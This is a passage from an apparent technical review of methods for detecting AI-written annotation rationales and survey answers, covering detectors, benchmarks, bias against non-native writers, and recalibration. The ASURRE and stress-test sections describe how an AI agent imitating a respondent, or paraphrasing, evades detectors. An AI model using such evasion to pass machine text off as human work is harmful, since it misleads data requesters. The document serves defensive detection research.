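Xu and Malkin mention screen recording as a last resort and as a way to collect ground truth. If annotators agreed to be recorded, a requester could measure how often rules based on pasting, timing and pointer activity flag people who worked alone. Screen recording intrudes on privacy, and it would still miss annotators getting help from a phone.

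## Benchmarks of written feedback: style and consistency across answers

A requester that buys finished batches of preference data cannot inspect keystrokes, but it usually receives the written rationales. Researchers usually test text detectors on human writing from before chatbots were common, so the labels are more certain than in live work. But the test texts are mostly news stories, essays and survey answers, which differ from rationales in length and content.

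### What detectors measure in a text

Stylometry is a way to infer who or what wrote a text from measurable features of its style, such as sentence length, punctuation, the frequency of common words, or the number of different words divided by the total. These features take little computation, and a reviewer can see which one caused a flag. But a two-sentence rationale has only two sentence lengths and a few punctuation marks, so each feature is very noisy.

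Token-probability methods use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The model assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. The simplest score, log-likelihood, is the average logarithm of these probabilities. Language models tend to generate likely words, so their text usually scores higher than text written by a person.

The topic also affects this score. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, a language model assigned the passage a low probability, which made it look human-written. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two similar language models. It divides the text's log-perplexity (log-likelihood with the sign reversed) by a cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's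 predictions are under the other. An odd topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low if the words are about as predictable as a model's own choices. The capybara passage scored 0.73, and Binoculars labels text machine-written when it scores below 0.901.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, instead compare the writer's words with alternatives that a language model would have considered at the same points. Their core quantity is

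d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the total log-probability of the text x. The method draws thousands of alternatives for each token from a model's predictions at that position, given the original text before it. The mean and standard deviation of the draws' total log-probabilities are μ and σ, so the score d is the number of standard deviations by which the actual text's log-probability exceeds the mean. In the researchers' tests, human text typically scored near 0 and machine text near 3. An older method, DetectGPT, measures a similar difference by rewriting the passage about a hundred times and checking whether its probability drops, but it took 340 times as long.

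Trained classifiers learn to distinguish human from machine text using labeled examples of both. Developers often build them by further training RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Veselovsky and colleagues built a classifier of this general kind for medical summaries, and it did well because its training examples came from the same task.

### Why short rationales are hard to judge

Longer texts are easier to classify because each token adds a little evidence. If a writer's word choices stay equally predictable, the numerator of d grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Because the method draws the alternatives independently at each position, σ grows only with the square root of that number, so the score also grows with the square root of the length. Suppose 200-token machine texts score 3 on average and human texts 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that wrongly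 flags 5% of the human texts then flags 91% of the machine texts. At 30 tokens, the average machine score falls to 3 × √(30/200), or 1.16, and the same threshold flags only 31% of them.

Measured results are worse than this idealized case. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, with machine text from two small open models. They set a separate threshold for each length to flag about 5% of human passages. These are the true positive rates at those thresholds.

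| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% |

A rationale of 10 to 50 words has roughly 13 to 65 tokens. At the bottom of that range, detection by log-likelihood does no better than chance. Janga and Zhan extrapolate that this method would need about 1,100 tokens to detect 80% of machine-written texts.

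Thresholds set on long texts can also wrongly flag short human texts as AI-generated. When the researchers applied the 200-token threshold for Binoculars to 10-token passages, it flagged 29.4% of the human ones, because scores vary more in short texts. *DetectRL-X* (2026) found that log-likelihoods for human text also vary more in short passages, with a standard deviation of 0.83 at 64 tokens and 0.42 at 512. In Janga and Zhan's test, however, the long-text threshold for log-likelihood flagged only 1.0% of short human passages. The average log-likelihood of human text also drops in short passages, probably because the first few words have little context to make them predictable.

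Setting thresholds by length controls the false positive rate but doesn't restore the lost power. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule that withholds a verdict when a detector can't plausibly reach a chosen true positive rate at the passage's length. Even when that minimum rate is set at 30%, the rule gives no verdict on passages of 100 tokens or fewer, which would include nearly every rationale in HelpSteer3-Preference.

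Trained classifiers can do much better on short text when they are trained on similar text. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 on 25-character fragments and 0.97 on 100-character fragments. It was trained separately for each length, on fragments from the same collection of academic texts. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) shortened student essays from about 300 words to 50 and found that every detector got worse, with RoBERTa losing the least. Short texts can therefore contain a usable signal, but to use it, a requester would need labeled examples of the kind of rationale it collects.

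### A reward model's preference for machine text

Developers often train chatbots to score highly with a reward model, so such a model might rate a chatbot's writing above a person's. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, found that a publicly available reward model separated GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 0.928, but the average across stories, news and biomedical answers was only 0.790.

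They then trained the reward model further on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. They used the same loss as for ordinary preference data, but always recorded the machine's answer as the winner. This raised the average AUROC on GPT-4 text to 0.905. To keep the model from fitting ChatGPT's writing too closely, they added a penalty for changing its scores on its original training data, and the average rose to 0.955. Finally, they had another model rephrase half of each human text and trained the reward model to rank these mixed texts between human and machine ones, which raised the average to 0.979. At a 1% false positive rate, the three steps together raised the true positive rate from 16.7% to 77.0%.

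ReMoDetect performed well on text it hadn't been trained on. Its AUROC on stories by Claude 3 Opus was 0.995, while an ordinary classifier trained on the same human and ChatGPT answers scored 0.241. When another model rephrased Claude 3 Opus text, ReMoDetect's average fell from 0.986 to 0.911. It reached 0.941 with 60 words of Claude 3 Opus text, while Fast-DetectGPT needed 210 words to reach 0.918. ReMoDetect was weaker on news articles by Gemini Pro, at 0.745.

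*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results for reward models in general. On a benchmark that varied topics, generating models and attacks, ReMoDetect scored 0.90 to 0.92, but the reward model it started from scored only 0.70 to 0.73. Two other reward models scored 0.45 to 0.51, at chance or slightly below. Evidently, not every reward model prefers machine text, and much of ReMoDetect's accuracy comes from its extra training.

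Their alternative needs no preference data. It scores a text x by log(p_chatbot(x) / p_base(x)), where the base model is the one the chatbot was trained from, so text that chatbot training made more likely gets a high score. This method reached 0.97 to 0.98 with a small Llama model, but only 0.85 to 0.88 with a small Gemma model. The machine texts in this benchmark came from systems of the GPT-3.5 generation, so these figures don't show how well either method would work on text from current chatbots.

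A requester could use ReMoDetect on rationales by treating the annotation instructions as the prompt and the rationale as the response. Before the extra training, Lee, Tack and Shin saw a smaller gap between human and machine scores on expert biomedical answers than on essays and stories. The gap may also be smaller for rationales about science and code comparisons, since specialists write those too.

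### ASURRE: three surveys and an imitated respondent

Like annotators, survey respondents each write several short texts in a row. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) introduces ASURRE, a benchmark built from three public surveys of PhD students about their experience (2019), researchers about social media (2017), and technology workers about mental health (2017 and 2018). All the answers predate widespread use of language models, so the human half of the data is as certain to be human-written as such data can be. The answers are very short. The median respondent wrote a total of 26 words in the PhD survey, nine in the social media survey and 45 in the mental health survey, spread over as many as ten text fields.

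The researchers simulated three ways of using AI, including revision and full generation. In revision, a model polishes a respondent's own answer without changing its meaning. In full generation, a model receives only the question and writes an answer. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for these two methods.

The most elaborate method, agentic completion, imitates a particular person. A language model reads a real respondent's answers and writes a portrait of them, covering mood, command of English, seriousness, themes and usual answer length. A separate agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets the portrait but not the answers. It fills in the survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers in memory, and may skip questions. A final pass removes typical signs of AI writing and makes the text somewhat more informal. The agent ran in four modes: with no added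 constraints, with more skipped questions, with restricted answer lengths, and with both constraints.

The researchers scored each answer with six existing detectors and averaged the scores for each respondent. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three surveys. For the agent, the range also covers its four modes.

| Detector | Revision | Full generation | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.62–0.66 | 0.78–0.93 | 0.40–0.68 |
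| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.64–0.74 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.44–0.62 |
| DetectGPT | 0.49–0.64 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.51–0.65 |
| Binoculars | 0.44–0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.51–0.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b, asked directly | 0.60–0.63 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.41–0.52 |
| RADAR, a trained classifier | 0.29–0.40 | 0.25–0.62 | 0.23–0.59 |

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie report top scores of 0.79 to 0.93 on full generation. The best detector for each survey reached 0.90 on the PhD survey, 0.93 on the social media survey and 0.81 on the mental health survey. Most detectors stayed near chance against the agent. RADAR often ranked human answers as more machine-like than machine answers. Reversing its scores would have helped in those cases, but a requester can't know to do that without labeled examples.

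The high scores on full generation may be partly due to length. The generated answers were about twice as long as the human ones, and Janga and Zhan found that log-likelihood rises with length even in human-written text. The same detectors could score lower on preference rationales, where a word limit applies to everyone.

Chatbot revision of an annotator's own writing is also hard to detect, though it matters less. If an annotator forms a judgment and has a chatbot fix the grammar of the written reason, the preference label is still the annotator's own. A requester may object because the project forbids such tools, but the revision should do little harm to a reward model trained on the labels.

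### SPABD: measuring the whole set of answers

The agent's individual answers looked human, but its habits across a survey did not. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie measure four cues for each respondent:

- the number of words in the shortest answer;
- the variation in answer length, meaning the standard deviation divided by the mean;
- the average similarity in meaning between each answer and its question;
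- the number of questions answered.

They expected AI use to raise every cue except length variation, which it should lower. In the PhD survey, the median person's shortest answer was two words and the median free-running agent's was six. Length variation was 0.67 for people and 0.33 for the agent. In the mental health survey, the median person answered two questions, while the agent answered all ten.

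Their detector, SPABD, compares a respondent with a few known human respondents, five by default. For each cue it takes the references' median and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the references from that median. It then computes

score = (respondent's value − median) / MAD

and reverses the sign for length variation, so that a higher score always means more machine-like. The largest of the four scores becomes the respondent's final score.

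Suppose five known PhD students have length variations of 0.35, 0.42, 0.67, 0.90 and 0.95. The median is 0.67, the distances from it are 0.32, 0.25, 0, 0.23 and 0.28, and the MAD is 0.25. A respondent with the agent's typical variation of 0.33 gets (0.33 − 0.67) / 0.25 = −1.36, or 1.36 after the sign change. This is hardly unusual, since a typical reference lies about one MAD from the median. Suppose this respondent's shortest answer also has six words, while the references have a median of two and a MAD of one. That cue scores 4, so the final score is 4 unless another cue scores higher.

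SPABD uses the largest of its four cue scores, which makes evasion harder because an agent has to look human on all four cues. The researchers tested this on the mental health survey with a Gemini model told to leave a few questions blank and vary its answer lengths. It guessed the lengths well enough to make both length cues misleading, but it still answered far more questions than people did. SPABD's AUROC fell from 0.895 to 0.839, while a version that averaged the cues fell from 0.899 to 0.722. However, an honest respondent with only one unusual habit can also get a high score from SPABD.

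Across the three surveys and four agent modes, SPABD's mean AUROC was 0.75, against 0.61 for existing detectors. The 0.61 figure uses the best of the six existing detectors in each setting, which gives them an advantage in the comparison. SPABD scored higher in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the social media survey when the agent followed both constraints.

SPABD caught 27.7% of the agents at a 5% false positive rate and 15.5% at a 1% rate, compared with 12.0% and 4.5% for the best existing detector. If 100 of 1,000 respondents were agents, SPABD would flag about 28 agents and 45 people at the 5% rate, so about 38% of those flagged would be agents. At the 1% rate, it would flag about 16 agents and nine people. About 63% of those flagged would be agents, but it would miss about 84 others.

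Results varied widely between surveys. At a 5% false positive rate, SPABD caught 44.6% of agents in the mental health survey but only 10.5% in the social media survey, where the best existing detector caught 15.3%. Five references are too few to locate a threshold that only 5% of people exceed, so a requester would need a larger verified sample or could instead review the highest scores by hand. In a separate test, 43% of the ten highest-scoring respondents were agents when agents made up 10% of the pool, and 29% when they made up 5%.

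### When the model, survey or references change

SPABD's score changed little with the model behind the agent, though the researchers tested this only in the mental health survey. With the agent free to answer as it liked, SPABD reached 0.886 on Claude Sonnet, 0.909 on gpt-oss-120b and 0.895 on Gemini. The best existing detector reached 0.55 to 0.66, and a different detector did best for each model. But people answer few of the questions in this survey, and the agent had no instruction to skip any. The result shows that several models answer more questions than people do, but not that SPABD works on any model.

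The other tests averaged over the agent's modes in all three surveys.

| Condition | SPABD's mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five human references, all text fields | 0.751 |
| One of the five references is machine-written | 0.730 |
| Two of the five references are machine-written | 0.692 |
| References come from another survey | 0.646 |
| Only the first half of the text fields | 0.655 |
| Only the first quarter of the text fields | 0.612 |

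One or two bad references do limited damage because outliers have little effect on a median. Discarding extreme references recovered about half of the loss. Using 100 references raised the mean AUROC slightly, to 0.79, and made it depend far less on which people the researchers drew.

Using references from the wrong survey is a more serious problem, because what counts as a normal respondent depends on the questionnaire. With those references, the method beat the best existing detector's average in only 14 of 24 combinations of survey and agent mode. The score on the mental health survey fell by 0.227 because people in the other surveys answer more questions.

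The researchers also used a search program to choose cues and their directions on two surveys, then applied its choices to the third. This version averaged 0.668, below SPABD's 0.751, and the program picked different cues each time. One of SPABD's fixed assumptions, that the agent's answers are more similar to the questions than people's are, was wrong for the mental health survey.

SPABD flagged a smaller share of non-native English speakers than native speakers in the two surveys with enough data to compare them. At an overall false positive rate of 5%, it flagged 0.6% of non-native and 2.4% of native speakers in the PhD survey, and 3.0% and 7.5% in the social media survey. Non-native speakers' answers tended to be shorter and less closely tied to the questions, which SPABD treats as signs of a human author. The researchers still recommend human review over automatic rejection or withheld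 pay.

### From surveys to preference rationales

Judging a person's whole output should carry over well, since an annotator may write hundreds of rationales where a survey respondent writes six. The extra text makes measures such as length variation far steadier and also helps the text detectors. Fifty rationales of 30 tokens add up to 1,500, more than the 1,100 that Janga and Zhan estimated for log-likelihood. The real gain would be smaller, because they also found that the average gap between human and machine scores shrinks in short passages, and joining passages doesn't restore it. The requester can collect references from its own project, ideally by watching a few annotators work.

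SPABD's four cues carry over less well to preference data. Annotators usually have to write a reason for every comparison, so a requester can't use the number of answers, which was the strongest cue in the mental health survey. The word limit makes answers from people and chatbots closer in length. Similarity to the question also has to be redefined, because a good rationale should refer to the two responses, and one that quotes them will be very similar to them whether or not a chatbot helped write it.

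Genuine rationales may also be unusually uniform, which would raise false positives for detectors that look for predictable text. A language model sorted annotators' justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier Nvidia dataset. It classified 90.1% as being about matters close to the project's own criteria, such as helpfulness, and only 5.9% as being about style. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style, and many honest annotators will therefore have written nearly the same sentence.

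*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) scored each survey answer by its similarity to the closest answer that language models gave to the same question. A requester could check rationales in a similar way, by asking several chatbots to justify each possible verdict and comparing the results with the submitted rationale. But a close match wouldn't prove that a chatbot wrote the rationale, because honest annotators who notice the same factual error will write rationales that resemble each other's and those of any chatbot that notices it.

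No published benchmark appears to test a detector on both real and machine-written preference rationales. The closest evidence comes from surveys, some of which have more reliable ground truth than others. Four of the seven surveys in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answers flagged in those four are almost certainly false positives. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) examined two live Prolific surveys and judged suspect answers by hand and with a commercial detector, but had no confirmed record of who had used AI.

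Researchers could build the missing benchmark from HelpSteer3-Preference by having chatbots write rationales for the same comparisons under the same word limit. The human half would be less certain to be human-written than ASURRE's, because some annotators may have used chatbots despite the ban.

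## Stress tests of text detectors: new models, new writers and edited text

A requester who wants to check rationales has to use a detector developed on other kinds of text, from other writers and probably older chatbots. To estimate how much accuracy is lost, researchers run stress tests. They keep the detector the same, change one condition, such as the model that wrote the machine text, and measure accuracy again. These tests used news, essays, abstracts and reviews, so they are a better guide to which changes reduce accuracy most than to the error rates a requester would see on rationales.

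### New generating models

In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested 12 detectors on text from 11 models in eight domains, including news, recipes and poetry. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human texts, then counted how many machine texts it caught. A RoBERTa classifier whose machine-written training examples all came from GPT-2 caught 96.3% of GPT-2's texts but only 33.8% of GPT-4's. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, could not be set to 5% because it flagged at least 16.9% of the human texts at every threshold.

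Binoculars, a detector that needs no training examples, caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts and 91.9% of GPT-4's. It did much worse on base models, which have not been tuned for chat, catching 62.3% of texts from Mistral and 45.2% from MPT. Using a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse words, lowered detection by up to 38 points. Annotators mostly use ordinary chat products, so the chatbot figures are more relevant to them.

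Those good results on chatbots did not carry over to all newer ones. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, ran existing detectors on three recent benchmarks. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both had an AUROC of 0.91 on one benchmark, HART, but scored 0.46 and 0.47 on another, GEN, slightly worse than guessing. Log-likelihood scored 0.78 on GEN's texts from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.03 on texts from the smaller gpt-oss-20b. An AUROC of 0.03 means the detector ranked almost every machine text as more human than the human ones. Reversing the scores would have helped, as with RADAR on the survey answers, but only for gpt-oss-20b.

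Tang and colleagues propose their own detector, which measures how much the earlier text raises the probability of each word and compares this with the increase expected under a language model. It scored 0.94 on GEN and 0.98 on HART, but caught only 37% of the gpt-oss-20b texts at a 5% false positive rate. These are the developers' own figures.

Commercial detectors can also fall behind new models. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) had language models rewrite scientific abstracts and submitted the results to Pangram, a commercial detector that had been nearly perfect on older models. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram labeled only 34% of its abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. Detection improved greatly after an update in May. Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4 texts, and the researchers suggest that text length or their prompt may explain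 the difference. If their figure is right for text of this kind, an annotator who switched to GPT-5.4 in March had a fairly good chance of evading Pangram for about two months without disguising the text.

### New domains, languages and lengths

A change in the type of text can hurt a trained classifier more than a change in the model that generated it. *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on academic abstracts, news, stories and reviews. A RoBERTa classifier's F1 fell from 99.8% on domains it had trained on to 83.0% on new ones, but only from 99.6% to 91.8% on text from new models. Binoculars barely changed between domains, but its F1 was only 78% to begin with.

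The successor benchmark, *DetectRL-X*, repeats these tests in eight languages with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Max. Its researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in the training data. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for human and machine text. A detector that labeled every text human would score 33%.

| What changed | mDeBERTa classifier | XLM-RoBERTa classifier | Binoculars |
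|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.5% | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| Generating model | 99.2% | 99.1% | 59.8% |
| Text length | 98.9% | 98.4% | 66.2% |
| Language | 95.7% | 88.4% | 60.5% |
| Domain | 90.9% | 85.0% | 58.4% |
| Machine text paraphrased | 63.9% | 64.1% | 41.1% |

Testing the classifiers on text from an unseen model made almost no difference here, which seems to conflict with the Pangram result. This is probably because they were trained on text from several chatbots, and the one left out resembled the others. A classifier that Ren and colleagues trained only on Llama 3.3 text caught 55% of the abstracts rewritten by gpt-oss-120b. They also found that detectors transfer better between similar models, such as those in the Gemini family.

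The small effect of length also may not hold for preference rationales, because the benchmark's shortest passages have 64 tokens, about as many as the longest rationales in HelpSteer3-Preference. At that length, the mDeBERTa classifier told human from machine text with an F1 of 96%, but its F1 fell to 66% when it also had to recognize human text that a language model had revised.

### Paraphrased and edited text

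Paraphrasing reduced detection the most in DetectRL-X, but in RAID it barely affected Binoculars, which caught 79.6% of machine texts before and 80.3% after. Replacing some words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate to 43.5%. The classifier trained on GPT-2 caught more machine texts after paraphrasing (72.9%) than before (56.7%). Dugan and colleagues think the paraphrasing program, which is about as old as GPT-2, made the texts more like the classifier's training data. A published figure for "robustness to paraphrase" therefore depends on which detector and editing tool were tested together, and is a poor guide to how any other pair would perform.

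When text has been edited, a detector can try to identify who wrote the draft or who produced the final wording. An annotator may write a reason and have a chatbot polish it, or have a chatbot write the reason and then reword it by hand. HART contains examples of both kinds. Tang and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.89 at telling whether a person or a machine wrote the draft, but only 0.66 at telling which produced the final wording. This is roughly what a requester would want, since the origin of the draft is a better clue to who made the judgment. The AUROC for the draft's origin was lower, at 0.77, when every text had been edited and the detector had to separate human drafts edited by a model from machine drafts that a person, model or tool had made more human.

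A classifier trained to recognize polished human text as a separate category works well only on the kinds of text it was trained on. In DetectRL-X, the mDeBERTa classifier sorted texts into human, polished and machine-written with an F1 of 95.8% at the 1% threshold. Its F1 fell to 61.5% on an unseen domain.

### New writers

Changing the human writers affects the false positive rate, so the people harmed are honest writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this problem. On average, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, compared with 5.2% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

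Besides first language, the two groups differed in other ways, such as age and essay topic. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the word choices in the TOEFL essays. The false positive rate fell to 11.8%, even though ChatGPT had now edited them. Simplifying the word choices in the American essays raised their false positive rate to 56.7%. Plain vocabulary evidently drove much of the effect. The samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2 to measure how predictable the text was.

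Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, each paired with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor, so that the author and content stayed the same and only the polish changed. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. Nearly every flag on a document from before ChatGPT must be a mistake. These are the false positive rates of six of the detectors at their standard settings.

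| Detector | Original | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing lowered some of these rates and raised others, which suggests that not every detector penalizes non-native English. A requester therefore has to measure the bias of the detector it uses. The study has no manuscripts by native writers, so it can't measure the gap between native and non-native writers. It also has no text known to be machine-written, so the near-zero rate for Binoculars could come with a low detection rate.

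Short texts may make the problem worse. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) relays a claim by Turnitin, a detection company, that its detector has a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts of under 300 words. Even if that is true, it doesn't help annotators, whose rationales are far shorter. The same paper mentions anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI, but large measurements like those for non-native writers are lacking. (SPABD, by contrast, flagged non-native speakers less often than native ones.)

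Writing in a single community also changes over time. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on scientific abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones, all from before ChatGPT. It wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as AI-written, and 26.6% of those from 2020. A popular method for estimating the share of AI text in a collection, also trained on 2010 data, gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, though the true share was essentially zero in both years.

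### Why AUROC can stay high while a threshold fails

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks texts, so it doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount. But if the threshold stays fixed, a larger number of honest people will score above it.

Suppose that scores for genuine rationales follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that scores for machine-written ones follow the same curve around 4. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of genuine rationales and 95% of machine-written ones. The requester then hires new annotators who write more formally, and their genuine rationales score 0.68 on average. The same threshold now flags 5% of genuine rationales. AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.991, and it would not have changed if the machine-written scores had also risen by 0.68.

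One real example is the RoBERTa detector described in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), which had an AUROC of 0.908 on Wikipedia text but a default threshold that was badly misplaced for that text. Other detectors drift less. When Tang and colleagues set their threshold for a 5% false positive rate on GEN and kept it for the other benchmarks, the highest rate they saw was 6.95%.

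A high AUROC can also hide a low detection rate at strict false positive limits, which moving the threshold won't fix. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa on nine of the ten domains in MAGE, a large benchmark, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. AUROC averaged 0.934, but the classifier gave 60.4% of the human texts a machine probability of at least 0.95. AUROC was still high because most machine texts scored even closer to 1. With a new threshold set in each domain to flag 1% of human texts, the classifier caught an average of 58.8% of machine texts. In a harder test, a classifier trained on one benchmark had an AUROC of 0.920 on another but caught only 4.2% of machine texts at the same false positive rate. Most human texts in that test scored below most machine texts, but a few scored so high that limiting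 false positives to 1% meant setting the threshold above nearly all the machine texts.

### Is there a limit on any detector?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that detection must fail as machine text becomes more like human text. They measure the difference between the two with total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest gap, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

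The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and at a 1% false positive rate it can catch at most 21% of machine texts. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. As TV approaches 0, the AUROC limit approaches 0.5, which is chance.

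Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but think it is too pessimistic in practice because it covers only a single text. With several texts from each source, the relevant distance is between whole collections. If the two sources differ at all, this distance approaches 1 exponentially as the number of texts grows.

This reply applies well to an annotator who submits many short rationales. Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and machine-written text is 0.2 for a single rationale, and the best possible detector flags 40% of genuine rationales and 60% of machine-written ones. That detector is nearly useless on one rationale. Over 200 independent rationales, though, it flags on average 80 from an honest annotator and 120 from one who fabricates everything, each with a standard deviation of about 7. A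 cutoff of 100 flags then misclassifies about two in a thousand annotators of either kind.

This example depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the annotator fabricates every rationale. Someone who uses a chatbot for a quarter of them can expect 90 flags, so the gap between them and an honest annotator is a quarter as large, and the requester needs about 16 times as many rationales to judge equally well. The second is that the annotator's honest writing triggers the detector no more often than average. If an honest annotator's natural English triggers it 60% of the time, more rationales only strengthen a false accusation.

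The theoretical limit on accuracy probably isn't holding back today's detectors. Ren and colleagues note that a classifier's average accuracy on human and machine text can't exceed (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. Their classifiers almost always exceeded 89% on single sentences when trained and tested on text from the same model, which implies a TV of at least 0.78. This result applies to scientific abstracts that a model rewrote from a simple prompt, and the distance could be smaller for rationales. On the abstracts, though, human and machine text are still far apart, and most of the failures come from training detectors on text unlike the text they are tested on.

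### Recalibrating, retraining, correcting and abstaining

The simplest remedy is to reset the threshold using genuine text from the same task. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, which turns a set of known scores into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. To keep the false positive rate at or below α, the requester scores n rationales known to be human-written, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 199 rationales and a target of 5%, that is the 190th score. A target of 1% needs at least 99 rationales.

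The guarantee holds only if new genuine rationales are exchangeable with the known ones, which roughly means that they could have come from the same pool. It no longer holds if the requester changes vendors or rewrites the instructions. Two hundred rationales from ten people are also weaker evidence about a new writer than one rationale from each of two hundred people.

Recalibration can't help a detector whose scores barely distinguish AI text from human text. In *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters, one detector caught 39.0% of AI posts and wrongly flagged 37.8% of human posts at its original threshold. After recalibration on disaster posts, it caught 10.4% of AI posts and wrongly flagged 6.7% of human posts.

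Retraining can improve the ranking itself. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to separate human, machine and mixed academic text, and it was 72.7% accurate on an unseen domain. Further training on labeled examples from that domain raised its accuracy to 91.5%. With only ten human and ten machine examples from each new MAGE domain, the true positive rate at 1% false positives rose modestly, from 58.8% to 62.5%, or to 69.0% when they combined the adapted classifier with the original. A requester can easily produce machine examples by giving its annotation instructions to each new chatbot. Verified human examples are harder to get, because anything written after 2022 may contain AI text.

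Ren and colleagues reduce the need for labels by retraining on the incoming texts. Their method starts from text known to be human or machine-written and searches the new, unlabeled batch for a group that differs from it. It works because text from one chatbot tends to be uniform. When the text came from a new model, the method detected about as much of it as a classifier trained on that model did. In the test of changing human writing, the version that started from machine text kept its false positive rate at about 10% from 2010 to 2020, though it caught less machine text. The approach suits preference data, which arrive in batches, but honest rationales can be uniform too.

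A requester that only wants to know how common fabrication is can use the correction from the earlier example of 65 flags among 1,000 annotators. As a formula, it is:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Distribution shift can bias this estimate in either direction. In the bell-curve example, the detector would flag 5% of rationales from an entirely honest group of new annotators. With the old rates of 1% and 95%, the formula gives (5 − 1) / (95 − 1), or about 4% fabricated, though none are. A new chatbot causes an underestimate. If 20% of rationales are fabricated and the detector catches 34% of them with no false positives, it flags 6.8% of all rationales. A requester who still believes the detector catches 96% of fabricated rationales would estimate the prevalence at about 7%.

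The formula also magnifies chance variation when the two rates are close. The CrisisFake detector's rates differ by 1.2 percentage points at its original threshold, so a one-point error in the share flagged would change the estimated prevalence by 83 points.

The last remedy is to give no verdict in doubtful cases. It is safer to identify these by known conditions, such as a text that is too short, a language the detector hasn't been tested on, or a chatbot released since its last update, than by scores near the middle of the scale. Ignoring middle scores would have done almost nothing for Shen and colleagues' classifier. On unseen domains, 99.4% of its scores were below 0.05 or above 0.95, and 31% of those confident verdicts were wrong. Under Janga and Zhan's length rule, almost no single rationale is long enough for a verdict. Dugan and colleagues go further and oppose using these detectors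 for any kind of punishment until evaluation standards improve. A requester could still use pooled scores to choose which annotators' work to review by hand.

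## Benchmarks of scores without text: recognising a language model's judgments

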